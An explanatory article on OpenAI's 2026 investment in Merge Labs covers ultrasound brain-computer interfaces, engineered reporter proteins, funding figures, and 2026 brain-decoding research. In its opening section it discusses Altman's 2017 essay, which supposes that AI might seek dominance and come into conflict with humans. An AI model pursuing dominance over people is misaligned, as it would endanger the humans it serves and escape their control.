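# OpenAI and Merge Labs: the investment and the planned AI models for brain-computer interfaces

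## Before the deal: Altman's idea of a merge and the first ultrasound experiments, 2017 to 2025

Merge Labs is a research company in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants to read and influence brain activity with ultrasound and engineered proteins. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded it with five others. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* that it was investing in the company and would collaborate with it on "scientific foundation models and other frontier tools". Altman had been writing about joining people to machines since 2017, and much of the science comes from experiments at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) that predate the company.

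A brain-computer interface (BCI) measures brain activity and turns it into commands or text for a computer. Some BCIs also send signals back to the brain. Decoding is the step in which software infers from a recording what a person intends, perceives or is trying to say. Bandwidth is the amount of usable information that passes between brain and machine per second. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT. A scientific foundation model learns from scientific data such as protein sequences or brain recordings.

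### Altman's essay

In *The Merge* (2017), Altman discussed a question then popular in Silicon Valley: when will humans and machines merge or, if they don't, when will AI or a genetically enhanced species surpass humans? He wrote that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075.

Altman's idea of a merge covered much more than brain implants. He thought the merge was gradual and had begun a few years earlier. In his view, phones already determined what people did and when, social media feeds how they felt, and search engines what they thought, while people in turn improved the algorithms. He thought the process could continue through electrodes, or everyone could become "really close friends with a chatbot".

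Altman argued that unless humanity destroys itself first, superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and BCIs will all arrive, because scientists eventually achieve whatever physics allows. He also argued that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put both on one team whose members care about each other's well-being. In the alternative he described, humans serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control) and fade into a side branch of evolution. He wanted the whole world to take this more seriously, since international coordination is slow.

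Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, a reply dated 7 December, objected that Altman assumes the machines will want to bring people along. This assumption is probably the weakest part of Altman's argument, because an AI that wants dominance badly enough to fight for it has no obvious reason to accept a slower partner, and Altman named no mechanism that would give it one. His evidence that the merge had begun also fits poorly with his hopeful picture of people and machines as a team whose members wish each other well. He reported becoming "extremely addicted to the internet" and finding it very hard to resist the algorithms.

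To improve on the phone, a BCI would have to do something the phone can't, and the usual suggestion is that it could transfer information faster. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and is now Altman's rival, has made that case for his own BCI company, Neuralink, since 2019. So it matters how quickly a given technology can read information from the brain.

### What electrodes reach

Electrodes were the established way to connect to the brain when Altman wrote, and they were still the fastest in 2025. They pick up the electrical pulses of neurons (nerve cells) directly, often sampling tens of thousands of times a second. Buntz (2025), in *Altman’s rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams*, reports speeds of 62 to 78 words a minute for academic teams' speech BCIs.

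Implanted electrodes cover little of the brain because each one registers only the neurons close to it. *Decoding motor plans using a closed-loop ultrasonic brain–machine interface* (Griggs, Norman and colleagues, 2023) reports that one implanted array samples about 4 mm by 4 mm of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. A human cortex laid flat would cover roughly 2,000 square centimetres, so a single array reaches less than a ten-thousandth of it. Covering more requires more open-brain surgery. *Single-trial decoding of movement intentions using functional ultrasound neuroimaging* (Norman, Maresca and colleagues, 2021) notes that implants also damage the tissue around them and degrade over time. Mechanical problems can occur too. In 2024, some of the electrode threads in Neuralink's first human participant pulled back, which reduced the number of usable channels until the company compensated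 in software. Electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) avoid surgery, but they blur together the activity of large volumes of brain.

### How functional ultrasound works

Functional ultrasound gives a wider view of the brain but has no direct contact with neurons. Caltech's *Window into the brain* compares ordinary medical ultrasound to the echolocation of bats. Functional ultrasound adds fast imaging and computation to track the brain's blood. The steps from thought to computer, with the settings that Griggs and colleagues used, are as follows.

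1. Neurons that become active use up energy, and the vessels near them deliver more blood.
2. A probe sends sound into the brain, and red blood cells scatter a little of it back. The probe worked at 15.6 megahertz (MHz) and fired 5,500 flat wavefronts a second, cycling through 11 slightly different angles. Combining each set of 11 echoes gave 500 images a second.
3. A filter removes the echoes of solid tissue, leaving those of moving blood. Two hundred filtered images, or 0.4 seconds' worth, add up to one map of blood volume.
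4. The system sent two such maps a second to a decoder, each about 0.8 seconds after the sound pulses ended.
5. The decoder compared the latest three maps with patterns from earlier trials, in which the right answer was known, and picked the likeliest intention.

The maps resolve detail of about 0.1 mm and extend roughly 2 cm below the surface. That range includes the most informative spots for eye movements, which lay 5 to 9 mm down, too deep for the common electrode arrays.

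The main weakness is that blood takes seconds to respond to nerve activity, and a faster scanner doesn't shorten that delay. Griggs and colleagues point to a partial workaround. Scanning at 100 images a second can reveal the order in which blood changes spread, to within about 10 milliseconds, and that order may carry information. Their equipment could not do this live.

The skull is the other obstacle. Functional ultrasound typically needs frequencies of 5 to 15 MHz to detect small changes in blood volume, and the skull weakens and distorts sound in that range, as *Microscale acoustic metamaterials as conformal sonotransparent skull prostheses* explains. Therapeutic ultrasound passes through the skull at 0.2 to 1 MHz, but lowering the imaging frequency to that range would blur the image. Sound travels through soft tissue at about 1,540 metres a second, so its wavelength is 0.1 mm at 15.6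 MHz and about 3 mm at 0.5 MHz, and an image cannot easily show details much smaller than a wavelength. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) found that nobody had yet imaged an adult brain through intact bone, without contrast agents, at a resolution good enough for large BCI studies.

### Three experiments

Around 2016, Caltech neuroscientist Richard Andersen and Caltech chemical engineer Mikhail Shapiro began working on ultrasound BCIs with French collaborators. Most of the evidence from before Merge Labs existed comes from three of their papers. Shapiro later co-founded the company, as did Sumner Norman, who worked on all three papers.

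In the 2021 study, Norman and colleagues tested whether the blood signal contains movement plans. They removed a piece of skull from each of two monkeys, left the dura (the tough membrane around the brain) intact, and placed the probe on it, above a region that helps plan movements. A monkey looked at a central mark while a target flashed on the left or right, remembered the side for about four seconds, and then moved its eyes there. In a second task, it moved a joystick instead. The decoder predicted the side using only images from the waiting period. It was right 78.6% of the time for eye movements and 88.5% for hand movements, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy in individual eye-movement runs ranged from 61.5% to 100%. Because the blood signal is delayed, accuracy rose above chance only about two seconds after the target appeared. The team did all the decoding afterwards, on recordings.

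Griggs and colleagues then ran the decoder in real time, again in two monkeys with opened skulls and intact dura. After 100 ordinary trials, the monkey had to keep its eyes on the central mark while the decoder's predictions moved a cursor. Accuracy peaked at 82% in one session with two directions and reached 45% with eight, where chance is 12.5%. In an earlier eight-direction session, most wrong predictions were for a direction adjacent to the correct one.

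These are good sessions from the better of the two animals. For the other monkey, the decoder's guesses among eight directions missed by 71 degrees on average, even with the help of earlier data, when random guessing would miss by 90. The decoder's stability over time may be the more durable finding. The 45% session started from a decoder trained on data 42 days old, which the team aligned with the new session in under a minute by matching images of the blood vessels. It beat chance by trial 13, while a session without old data had taken until trial 86. Electrode decoders typically need retraining every day. Griggs and colleagues used simple linear decoders and suggested that neural networks might do better, with data pooled across sessions to provide the additional training examples they need.

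In the third study, *Functional ultrasound imaging of human brain activity*, Rabut, Norman and colleagues (2024) worked with a man who had lost half his skull in emergency surgery after a skateboarding accident. Surgeons replaced the missing bone with a plexiglass-like plastic, 4 mm thick with a 2 mm window for the probe. The team scanned him at a resolution of 200 micrometres while he was awake and outside the operating room, joining dots on a screen and strumming a guitar. Charles Liu, a neurosurgeon on the team, says in Neuroscience News' *Transparent Skull Implant Enables Advanced Brain Imaging* that the implant reduced fidelity but left it high enough to be useful.

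The human result is easy to overrate because it comes from one patient, and the paper's abstract reports mapping and decoding activity in the dot task without giving an accuracy. The decoding was also coarser than in the monkeys, closer to telling whether he was doing the task than to reading a plan before he moved. Still, the window itself seems to work. *Mobile human brain imaging using functional ultrasound* (2025) describes how a different team has since scanned people with skull implants over 20 months, even while they walked.

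### How many bits a minute

Percentages from tasks with different numbers of choices are hard to compare, so BCI researchers often convert them into bits. One bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For N equally likely choices and accuracy P, the information in each trial is

$$B = \log_2 N + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{N-1}$$

Pure guessing gives zero, and perfect accuracy gives the full log₂ N. For the best eight-direction result, N = 8 and P = 0.45:

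$$B = 3 - 0.518 - 2.018 \approx 0.46 \text{ bits}$$

A trial lasted about 19.9 seconds, ignoring the brief movement phase: 5 seconds of fixation, 0.4 of cue, 5 of memory, 1.5 of holding and an 8-second gap. That allows three trials a minute and yields about 1.4 bits a minute. The two-direction task yields less, about 1 bit a minute at its peak accuracy of 82%.

Griggs and colleagues put the best electrode systems at roughly 29 to 90 characters a minute. If each character were an error-free pick from 26 letters, worth 4.7 bits, that would be about 140 to 420 bits a minute, or 100 to 300 times the rate of 1.4 bits a minute. At the lower rate, choosing one letter takes over three minutes.

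This is somewhat unfair to ultrasound, because the experimenters weren't trying to go fast and the task itself included long pauses. Counting only the cue and the memory period, 5.4 seconds, raises the figure to about 5 bits a minute. The formula also assumes that errors scatter evenly, so it gives too low a figure for a decoder whose misses tend to land near the target. But even a perfect decoder of eight directions, at one choice every 5.4 seconds, would deliver only about 33 bits a minute, so better software alone would not close the gap on this task. The system would need many more distinguishable choices per reading, perhaps from imaging more of the brain at once, or a signal that arrives sooner than the change in blood flow.

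### Proteins that ultrasound can detect

Shapiro's laboratory has spent over a decade on proteins that might supply such a signal. Certain aquatic microbes float by building gas vesicles, hollow protein shells about 100 nanometres across. The shell is 2 nanometres thick and keeps water out while letting gas in. The gas inside is less dense and easier to compress than the surrounding cell, so it returns a strong echo. In *Protein engineering*, Jin and Shapiro date the first use of gas vesicles in ultrasound imaging to 2014 and compare them to green fluorescent protein, the glowing jellyfish molecule that biologists use to label cells under a microscope. Ultrasound travels centimetres into tissue, much deeper than light, which scatters within a short distance.

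Researchers can inject the vesicles or give cells the genes to make their own. If a cell always makes them, the echo shows only where the cell is. A BCI needs a molecular reporter, an engineered protein whose echo changes when the cell is active, for instance by responding to the calcium that enters a neuron as it fires. Such a signal could be faster than one based on blood flow because it would come directly from the neurons, and engineers could restrict it to chosen types of cell. How much faster it would be depends on how quickly the protein responds and how strong an echo it gives. A design that works in a dish may be too faint or too slow in a brain.

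The published record before 2026 was strongest outside the brain. *Genomically mined acoustic reporter genes for real-time in vivo monitoring of tumors* (2023) describes genes that gave 38 times the contrast of the first generation in mammalian cells, and 9 times in bacteria. The team used them to follow tumours in mice by labelling cells other than neurons. Shapiro's group has a separate line of work on sensors that respond to a cell's chemistry. It was still extending that work in September 2026, when *Ultrasonic Reporter of Kinase Activity* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) described a sensor for an enzyme involved in cell signalling.

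Designing the genes may be easier than getting them into a person's neurons. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough across the brain, and making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

### From a nonprofit to a company

Norman and Tyson Aflalo, who later co-founded Merge Labs, first took ultrasound BCIs out of the university through a nonprofit, Forest Neurotech. It was a focused research organization, a nonprofit set up around one ambitious scientific project, and belonged to the incubator Convergent Research. Forest needed a scanner small enough to implant. In October 2023 Butterfly Network, which puts ultrasound hardware on a chip, announced a five-year agreement to develop one with Forest. AuntMinnie's *Butterfly Network enters agreement with Forest Neurotech* reports that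 the deal was worth $20 million to Butterfly in licence fees, chip purchases, services and milestone payments, including $3.5 million received on signing. Much of Forest's own work concerned mental health disorders, where a signal that lags by seconds is less of a problem because moods change more slowly.

Altman had meanwhile been looking for a BCI that sits outside the head. The journalist who wrote the Core Memory article heard him talk about it for at least three years, and put him in touch with Norman by text message around September 2024. Altman was also surveying the field with Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, whom he knew from the identity-verification company Tools for Humanity. Blania told Core Memory that they spoke to every kind of scientist and concluded that no existing approach was on track to achieve what they wanted. Norman had begun to think that a start-up could develop the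 technology further than a research nonprofit could.

In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Altman was working to co-found a start-up called Merge Labs. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Reportedly Launch Rival Brain-Chip Startup to Compete With Musk's Neuralink* presented this as a story about implanted electrodes, a natural guess that turned out to be wrong. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Sam Altman are reportedly creating a startup rival*, the planned valuation was $850 million, with most of the money to come from OpenAI's ventures team. At a press dinner that month, Altman said he would like to "think something and have ChatGPT respond to it", and that he might want the link to be "read-only". Such a link would send no signals into the brain and is much less ambitious than his 2017 idea of a merge.

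The technical direction emerged in October, when Alex Heath reported in The Verge that Altman had recruited Shapiro. Landymore, in *Sam Altman Funding Biomedical Startup to Read Human Brain Using Sound Waves*, took the hire as a sign that the company would use ultrasound, and Buntz expected it to sense brain activity through the intact skull. In December, WIRED reported the connection to Forest Neurotech. In January 2026, the founders described to Core Memory a less ambitious plan than the October coverage had suggested. Their first device might sit on the dura, beneath the skull, and an external one would come later, if at all.

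## January 2026: what OpenAI announced and the reasons it gave

Merge Labs introduced itself on 15 January 2026, and OpenAI published a statement of about 250 words the same day. Only one sentence in the statement contains a promise to collaborate, so its exact wording matters.

### OpenAI's case for brain interfaces

Drawing on the history of computing, OpenAI wrote that technology becomes more powerful and more useful whenever people gain "a more direct way to express intent". It called BCIs "an important new frontier" that would open new ways to communicate, learn and use technology. It said it was investing because it expected BCIs to give anyone a natural way to interact with AI.

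OpenAI's historical claim is easy to accept. The company gave no examples, but the mouse and the touchscreen would both fit. The claim is harder to extend to BCIs, because a signal taken straight from the brain can still be a worse way to express intent than a keyboard. In Caltech's monkey experiments, the best eight-direction result was about 1.4 bits a minute. OpenAI's argument applies only to a BCI that works better than people's hands and voices, and nobody had built one.

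The argument also depends on BCIs being useful to "anyone", including healthy people. A slow BCI can help a paralysed person a great deal, but it is of little use to a healthy one. OpenAI based its case on ease of use and didn't mention patients, medicine, ultrasound or proteins. It also didn't repeat Altman's 2017 argument that a merge could keep humans and machines from coming into conflict.

OpenAI made two claims about AI's role. The first is that AI will speed up Merge's research in bioengineering, neuroscience and device engineering. For example, it could propose proteins that return a stronger echo, find patterns in brain recordings, or simulate how sound from a probe spreads through tissue.

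OpenAI's other claim, about the eventual product, is that fast brain interfaces will work better with "AI operating systems" that would work out what a person intends, adjust to each user and stay reliable when the signals are sparse or noisy. OpenAI didn't define the term or name who would build these systems, but the abilities it listed match known problems in decoding, such as the gap in accuracy between Caltech's two monkeys.

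### One sentence of commitment

OpenAI promised to collaborate with Merge on "scientific foundation models and other frontier tools to accelerate progress". It did not write that it would build models to decode brain activity.

That reading came from the press. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs in Push Toward Brain-Computer Interfaces* said the collaboration would cover AI models "to help decode neural signals". Founded's *Merge Labs takes on the future of brain-computer fusion* likewise described a partnership focused on models that can interpret the brain's signals. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) recast "collaborate" as a pledge to help Merge "build" the models, and the AI operating system as something Merge plans to develop. It also speculated that Merge could ask OpenAI to train a language model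 on clinical data. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* and TechInformed stayed closer to the text, describing the collaboration as a way to speed up research.

The wording slightly favours the research reading, because OpenAI used the verb "accelerate" both in the promise and to describe what AI will do for Merge's research and development. But the promise comes straight after the sentence about AI operating systems, and "other frontier tools" could include almost anything. OpenAI also said it was investing because people would use BCIs to interact with AI, so it would be odd for it to take no interest in the decoding.

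Merge's job adverts fit either reading. In *Computational Neuroscientist jobs in United States*, Merge asked for experience with large sets of human or animal brain recordings, including functional ultrasound. It also wanted someone who could "think in scaling laws", meaning work out how a model's performance depends on its size and on the amount and quality of its data. Developers of foundation models plan their training this way, so Merge seems to intend to train large models on brain data. But in *MLE/MLOps/Full-stack DL engineer*, an advert for a senior machine-learning engineer, Merge listed the design of new molecules and the modelling of biological physics alongside signal processing and computer vision. OpenAI could help with any of these, and the adverts describe only what Merge wants its own staff to do. It's reasonable to guess that the collaboration will eventually include decoding,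 but OpenAI did not commit to that in January.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI gave no terms for the collaboration, so it is unclear whether Merge pays for the help or receives it as part of the investment, and whether the arrangement is exclusive. Exclusivity would decide whether Merge may work with OpenAI's competitors and whether OpenAI may help other BCI companies. OpenAI did not specify an amount of computing power, though that might be the most valuable thing it can offer a small laboratory. It set no timetable and did not commit to publishing models or results, so outsiders have no date by which to expect anything and no measure of success.

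The silence about brain data probably matters most for the people who will test the device. If OpenAI helps train a model on their recordings, the two companies have to settle who owns the recordings, who owns the model, and whether OpenAI may use either for its other products. TechInformed points to a 2024 report in which the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned about protecting brain data. In April of that year, Colorado added "neural data" to the sensitive information covered by its privacy law. Rules like Colorado's protect the person who produced the data, but they don't cover how two companies should divide the rights to a model trained on it.

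Short announcements rarely go into such things, and the companies may have agreed on all of them in private.

### The size of the round and OpenAI's part in it

Merge raised the money in a seed round, a start-up's first substantial fundraising. The Bloomberg reporter Swetlitz, in *Sam Altman’s Merge raises $367m to link brains and computers*, put the total at US$252 million (the headline figure is in Australian dollars), and Core Memory reported the same figure. According to SiliconANGLE, a source told TechCrunch the total was $250 million, which is probably the same sum rounded. Swetlitz reports that Neuralink is the only major BCI company to have raised more in one round. Neuralink raised $650 million in June 2025 at a valuation of about $9 billion.

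The investors included OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, who co-founded the video-game company Valve and has his own brain-technology company, Starfish Neuroscience. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI was the largest investor and that Bain Capital led the round. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that OpenAI led it, probably confusing the largest investor with the lead investor. The distinction matters because a lead investor usually negotiates the price and the main terms, and OpenAI's chief executive co-founded Merge Labs.

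The $252 million came from all the investors together. OpenAI contributed only part of it and has not disclosed how much. Some coverage credited OpenAI with the whole sum. Fintool's *OpenAI Bets $252M on Altman's Brain-Computer Startup, Challenging Musk's Neuralink* (2026) called the deal a $252 million investment by OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* treated the size of the round as the scale of OpenAI's investment, though it mentioned the other investors.

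The valuation of $850 million is less certain than the size of the round. It first appeared in August 2025 as a target, in the Financial Times. By January, TechInformed and others were giving it as the actual valuation, but Swetlitz writes that Merge did not disclose one. If the figure is right, it puts a rough ceiling on OpenAI's stake. Should the $850 million include the new money, the round bought

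$$\frac{252}{850} \approx 30\%$$

of the company. Should it exclude the new money, the share falls to

$$\frac{252}{850 + 252} \approx 23\%.$$

All the investors in the round share that percentage, so OpenAI's own stake must be lower, unless it acquired shares some other way.

Merge told Bloomberg that it had no immediate plans to raise more money. It had fewer than 50 employees at the time, and no president or chief executive. The money it had raised came to more than $5 million per employee, which would pay for many years of research at that size, though clinical trials and computing could use it up much faster.

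### Merge's own plan

Merge's launch post gave more detail about the technology than OpenAI's statement did and was more cautious about the timing. The company wanted to make BCIs far less invasive and to increase both their bandwidth and the share of the brain they reach "by several orders of magnitude". It planned to use molecules instead of electrodes, along with "deep-reaching modalities like ultrasound". It described itself as a research lab that would "think in decades rather than years".

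An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so "several" suggests at least a thousandfold increase, but Merge gave no unit or starting point. If Merge meant usable information, a thousand times the rate of the best speech BCIs would be more than 60,000 words a minute, far more than anyone can say or read. The target makes sense only if the link carries something other than words, such as images or sensations, or if Merge was counting raw data or the number of neurons it can reach. Shapiro told Bloomberg that a high-bandwidth link should let people do things that current interfaces barely allow. Merge said it was too early to say what those things were.

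Present implants usually connect to one region of the brain, such as the motor cortex for moving a cursor or a speech area for someone who can no longer talk. Norman told Core Memory that the brain is "the everything interface" and that a BCI connected to one part of it will never be enough. The founders hoped to get wide coverage with ultrasound and to use the proteins as molecular reporters, which Norman expected to give "much higher fidelity than ultrasound by itself". Shapiro added that ultrasound might also change brain activity, which would make the link two-way, unlike the "read-only" one Altman had described the previous August.

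Merge would not say how the proteins would get into the brain. Core Memory presumed that delivery would require gene therapy, and noted that most of the technologies involved do not yet exist in a form suitable for a mainstream medical device.

Several outlets made the plan sound less invasive than it is. Built In's *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI* called the technology noninvasive, and Fintool wrote of connecting brains to computers "without surgery". Merge promised only to "avoid implants into brain tissue". Its first device might rest on the dura, which would avoid brain tissue but still require surgery beneath the skull. Shapiro said the ultimate goal was a technology "non-invasive enough" for as many people as possible to use.

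Merge will start with medical trials in patients and turn to the general public later. Norman defended this order by arguing that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum," so technology that restores lost functions will eventually create new ones. This may be true of the engineering, but it is less convincing about the risks. Someone who cannot speak may accept an operation and a gene therapy to regain speech, but a healthy person would be taking the same risks to get something better than a phone. The device would therefore have to become much safer, much more useful, or both. OpenAI's hope of a natural link to AI for "anyone" depends on Merge expanding to the general public, for which Merge gave no date.

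### Blania's reason for building it

Alex Blania gave Core Memory a more ambitious reason for the project than OpenAI's. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, might arrive very soon. He believed people will need a way to use such systems to become more imaginative and creative and to understand more. He concluded that a device for this is "equally important as AGI itself because it makes this technology meaningful to us".

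While Altman's 2017 essay was about survival, Blania worried about whether people would get anything worthwhile out of very capable AI. His worry is reasonable, but it doesn't by itself justify a brain interface. People already learn from AI and make things with it through screens and speech, and Blania didn't explain why a faster link would make that more meaningful.

Another problem is timing. Blania thought AGI might arrive very soon, but he warned that Merge still faced "a lot of scientific risk" and would probably need many years. If he was right about both, people will live with AGI for a long time before the device that is supposed to make it meaningful exists. AI could shorten the wait by doing much of Merge's research. OpenAI predicted that AI would speed up that research but didn't say by how much.

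## What the AI models would have to do, and what has appeared by December 2026

AI could help Merge by decoding brain recordings or by designing the proteins that would make active neurons visible to ultrasound. OpenAI's pledge is loose enough to cover both. In 2026, other teams made decoding from outside the head much better, mostly using faster signals than ultrasound provides. OpenAI's own published work in these two areas is on protein design.

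### Training a decoder on many people

Training a decoder from scratch takes hours of labelled recordings, which a paralysed patient may be unable to provide. Developers therefore pretrain a model on unlabelled recordings from many people, then fine-tune it on a small labelled set from the new user.

Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) did this in *MEG-XL* with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They pretrained a model on about 300 hours of recordings from about 800 people.

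1. Software compresses the signal from each sensor into a string of codes, much as a language model breaks text into tokens.
2. The researchers hide 40% of a 2.5-minute recording, in blocks of three seconds, and the model learns to predict the missing codes. Shorter gaps would be too easy, because neighbouring moments look alike.
3. They then fine-tune the model on people listening to stories. For each word heard, it produces a set of numbers standing for the word's meaning, and the software ranks 50 candidate words by how closely they match.

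The score is how often the right word is among the model's top ten choices from the 50, so guessing gives 20%. With 13% of the training data, MEG-XL scored between 47% and 57% on three datasets, while the best of six other pretrained models scored 26% to 40%. On recordings from a single listener, however, a model trained only on labelled data did better than MEG-XL once about 2.5 hours of data were available.

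Decoding words from a new user's brain recordings remains difficult. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (Mantegna, Elvers and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which teams get 40, 20 or 10 minutes of recordings from each of 32 people, and none from another eight. For the 32, the baseline model, MEG-XL, put the right word in its top ten 43% of the time and ranked it first 6.2% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. The organisers estimate that this provides 0.014 bits of usable information per word. At 150 words a minute, that is about 2 bits a minute, barely more than Caltech's monkeys achieved with ultrasound. A different model reached 0.22 bits per word for one volunteer with about 80 hours of recordings.

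Some of the shortfall is in the software. In November, *MEG2text* (Yang and Duan, 2026) beat the published MEG-XL results by an average of 17 percentage points across four datasets, partly by correcting the implementation and partly by training a better final step for choosing the word. But all these tests use words that people heard, which are easier to arrange tests for than words they want to say. The tests may also overstate how well decoders read words from brain activity, since *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) reports that word decoders can exploit the timing of the recording windows, which researchers line up with the words.

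Differences between brains are a problem even with implanted electrodes, because surgeons place them differently in each patient. Tang, Spalding and Cogan (2026), in *Pretraining for Sample-Efficient Neural Interfaces*, gave their model the brain region of each electrode contact and its position relative to the others. Without both, pretraining made decoding worse than a simple baseline. With them, a decoder fitted to one person and tested on others needed about 164 labelled examples to match the accuracy that otherwise took 3,500. That accuracy was poor, at 0.587 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With pretraining and all the labels, it rose only to 0.608.

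### Whole sentences from Brain2Qwerty v2

*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, June 2026) introduced Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2, which reconstructs typed sentences from MEG. Nine healthy volunteers each spent 10 hours in the scanner and typed about 22,000 sentences in total. They heard each sentence, paused, and then typed it without seeing the text.

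In *Text Without Typing*, an encoder first turns the magnetic signal into characters. An "aligner" then groups the encoder's output into words and matches each word to a language model's representation of it. Finally, the language model, a fine-tuned version of the small open-weight Qwen3-4B, uses the characters and the word representations to write the most likely sentence.

Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) gives an average word accuracy of 61%, and 78% for the best participant. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* breaks the errors down by stage:

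| System | Wrong words | Wrong characters |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55% | 28% |
| Encoder with simple letter statistics | 43% | 26% |
| Full system with the language model | 39% | 31% |

The language model improves word accuracy by 16 points over the raw encoder, but simple statistics about which letters tend to follow each other achieve 12 of those points. It also lowers character accuracy, because it tends to produce fluent sentences even when the signal doesn't support them. For the weakest participant, it turned "cars are not allowed on this road" into "had she not fallen down the stairs". For someone who depends on the device to speak, such an error could be worse than gibberish, because a listener can't tell that anything went wrong.

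*Myovox* (2026), a paper on reading speech from facial muscles, concludes that adding a language model to a weak encoder gains fewer than 10 points. This understates the value of the letter statistics but fits the last step, from 43% to 39%. The finding also matters for OpenAI, which specialises in language models, because a better one would probably help Merge's decoding less than better recordings would.

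More training data reduced errors. In one comparison, training on all nine people instead of one cut the median word error rate from 66.5% to 47.8%. The encoder's character error rate fell from roughly 50% with 20 hours of data to roughly 25% with 90. Meta suggests that more data alone could narrow the gap with implants further. It may, but the gains will have to slow, because at the current rate of about 11 points per doubling of data, the character error rate would reach zero at around 400 hours.

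Implants are still far more accurate, getting fewer than 2% of words wrong in typing tasks. Meta calls its system "capable of real-time sentence decoding", but The Decoder writes that real-time use is still missing. Unlike its predecessor, the new version doesn't need to know when each key was pressed. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) points out that the scanner fills a room and that the people who most need the system can't type. Mantegna and colleagues likewise see no clear path from decoding typing to helping patients who cannot move their fingers.

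*Removing Timing Shortcuts* reports that the predecessor's character accuracy fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, close to chance, when synthetic signals replaced its brain signals, so timing explains little of its performance.

Meta's project also gives some evidence for OpenAI's claim that AI will speed up BCI research. Three agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 changed the decoder's code, ran experiments on their own, and found improvements that held for all nine participants. But when given a more open-ended task, they crashed most of their computing jobs. Agents have improved since then, so current ones may not fail this way.

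### Why ultrasound is harder

Merge would start with far less data. Researchers have collected MEG data for decades, while functional ultrasound data from humans has so far come from a few patients with an opening or a special implant in the skull. A model pretrained on MEG also cannot be applied directly to ultrasound, because the two methods measure different things at different speeds.

The delay in blood flow makes language especially hard to decode. At 150 words a minute, a person says or hears about a dozen words in five seconds, so the blood changes from all of them overlap. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which also tracks blood, has the same problem, and The Decoder cites an earlier fMRI study that got 92% to 94% of words wrong. Slow signals probably make pretraining less efficient too. Successive moments are more alike, so an hour of ultrasound would contain fewer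 distinct examples over time than an hour of MEG, though each ultrasound image has much finer spatial detail.

fMRI also provides the best reason for optimism. *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) describes a model for decoding what people see that works on new people and different scanners without fine-tuning. So a blood-based signal can transfer between brains. Pictures are a kinder test than speech, however, because a picture can stay in view for several seconds. Merge might do better to start with things that change slowly, such as mood or what someone is looking at, and leave sentences until it has a faster signal.

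Animal recordings could make up some of the shortage. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025) decodes human speech from implant recordings by combining an encoder pretrained across species with an audio language model. If the same approach works for ultrasound, recordings like those from Caltech's monkeys would be valuable for pretraining. Conduit and Hemispheric are instead relying on large non-invasive datasets, and Aleph, a start-up working on ultrasound through the skull, is collecting what it believes is the world's largest set of recordings of its kind.

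### Designing the proteins

A molecular reporter that responds directly to neurons would avoid much of the delay, and designing one is closer to work OpenAI has already done. In 2025, it built a model called GPT-4b micro with Retro Biosciences, a longevity company that Altman has funded. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes how the two companies used the model to redesign proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. In laboratory dishes, the redesigned proteins raised markers of that change to more than 50 times the level the natural proteins produced.

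OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), which summarises a report in Nature.

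An 11% success rate is very useful if a laboratory can test designs in batches. If each design succeeds independently, the chance of at least one success among 20 is

$$1 - (1 - 0.11)^{20} \approx 90\%.$$

A reporter has to do more than bind, though. In one existing kind of sensor, a protein on the outside of the gas vesicle stiffens its shell. When a particular chemical signal, such as calcium, reaches that protein, the shell's stiffness changes and so does the echo. A version for a BCI would have to respond quickly, change the echo enough for a scanner to detect, and assemble inside a human neuron without harming it. If each requirement were as hard to meet as binding and independent of the others, only about one design in 750 would meet all three. The real odds could be much better or worse, but even with AI, laboratories would have to test many designs in living cells.

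Models could still shorten the search by proposing faster or louder variants, learning from each round of tests, or finding versions that need fewer genes. Neither OpenAI nor Merge appears to have announced a joint project to design reporters, so the connection to Merge is an inference from the companies' interests.

### Getting the genes into the brain

Even a good reporter would be useless without a way to deliver it into cells. The usual carrier for gene therapy is adeno-associated virus (AAV), whose genes scientists replace with others. It holds only about 4,700 letters of DNA. Gas vesicles need several genes, so the full set may have to be split between viruses, and a cell that receives only part of the set makes no vesicles.

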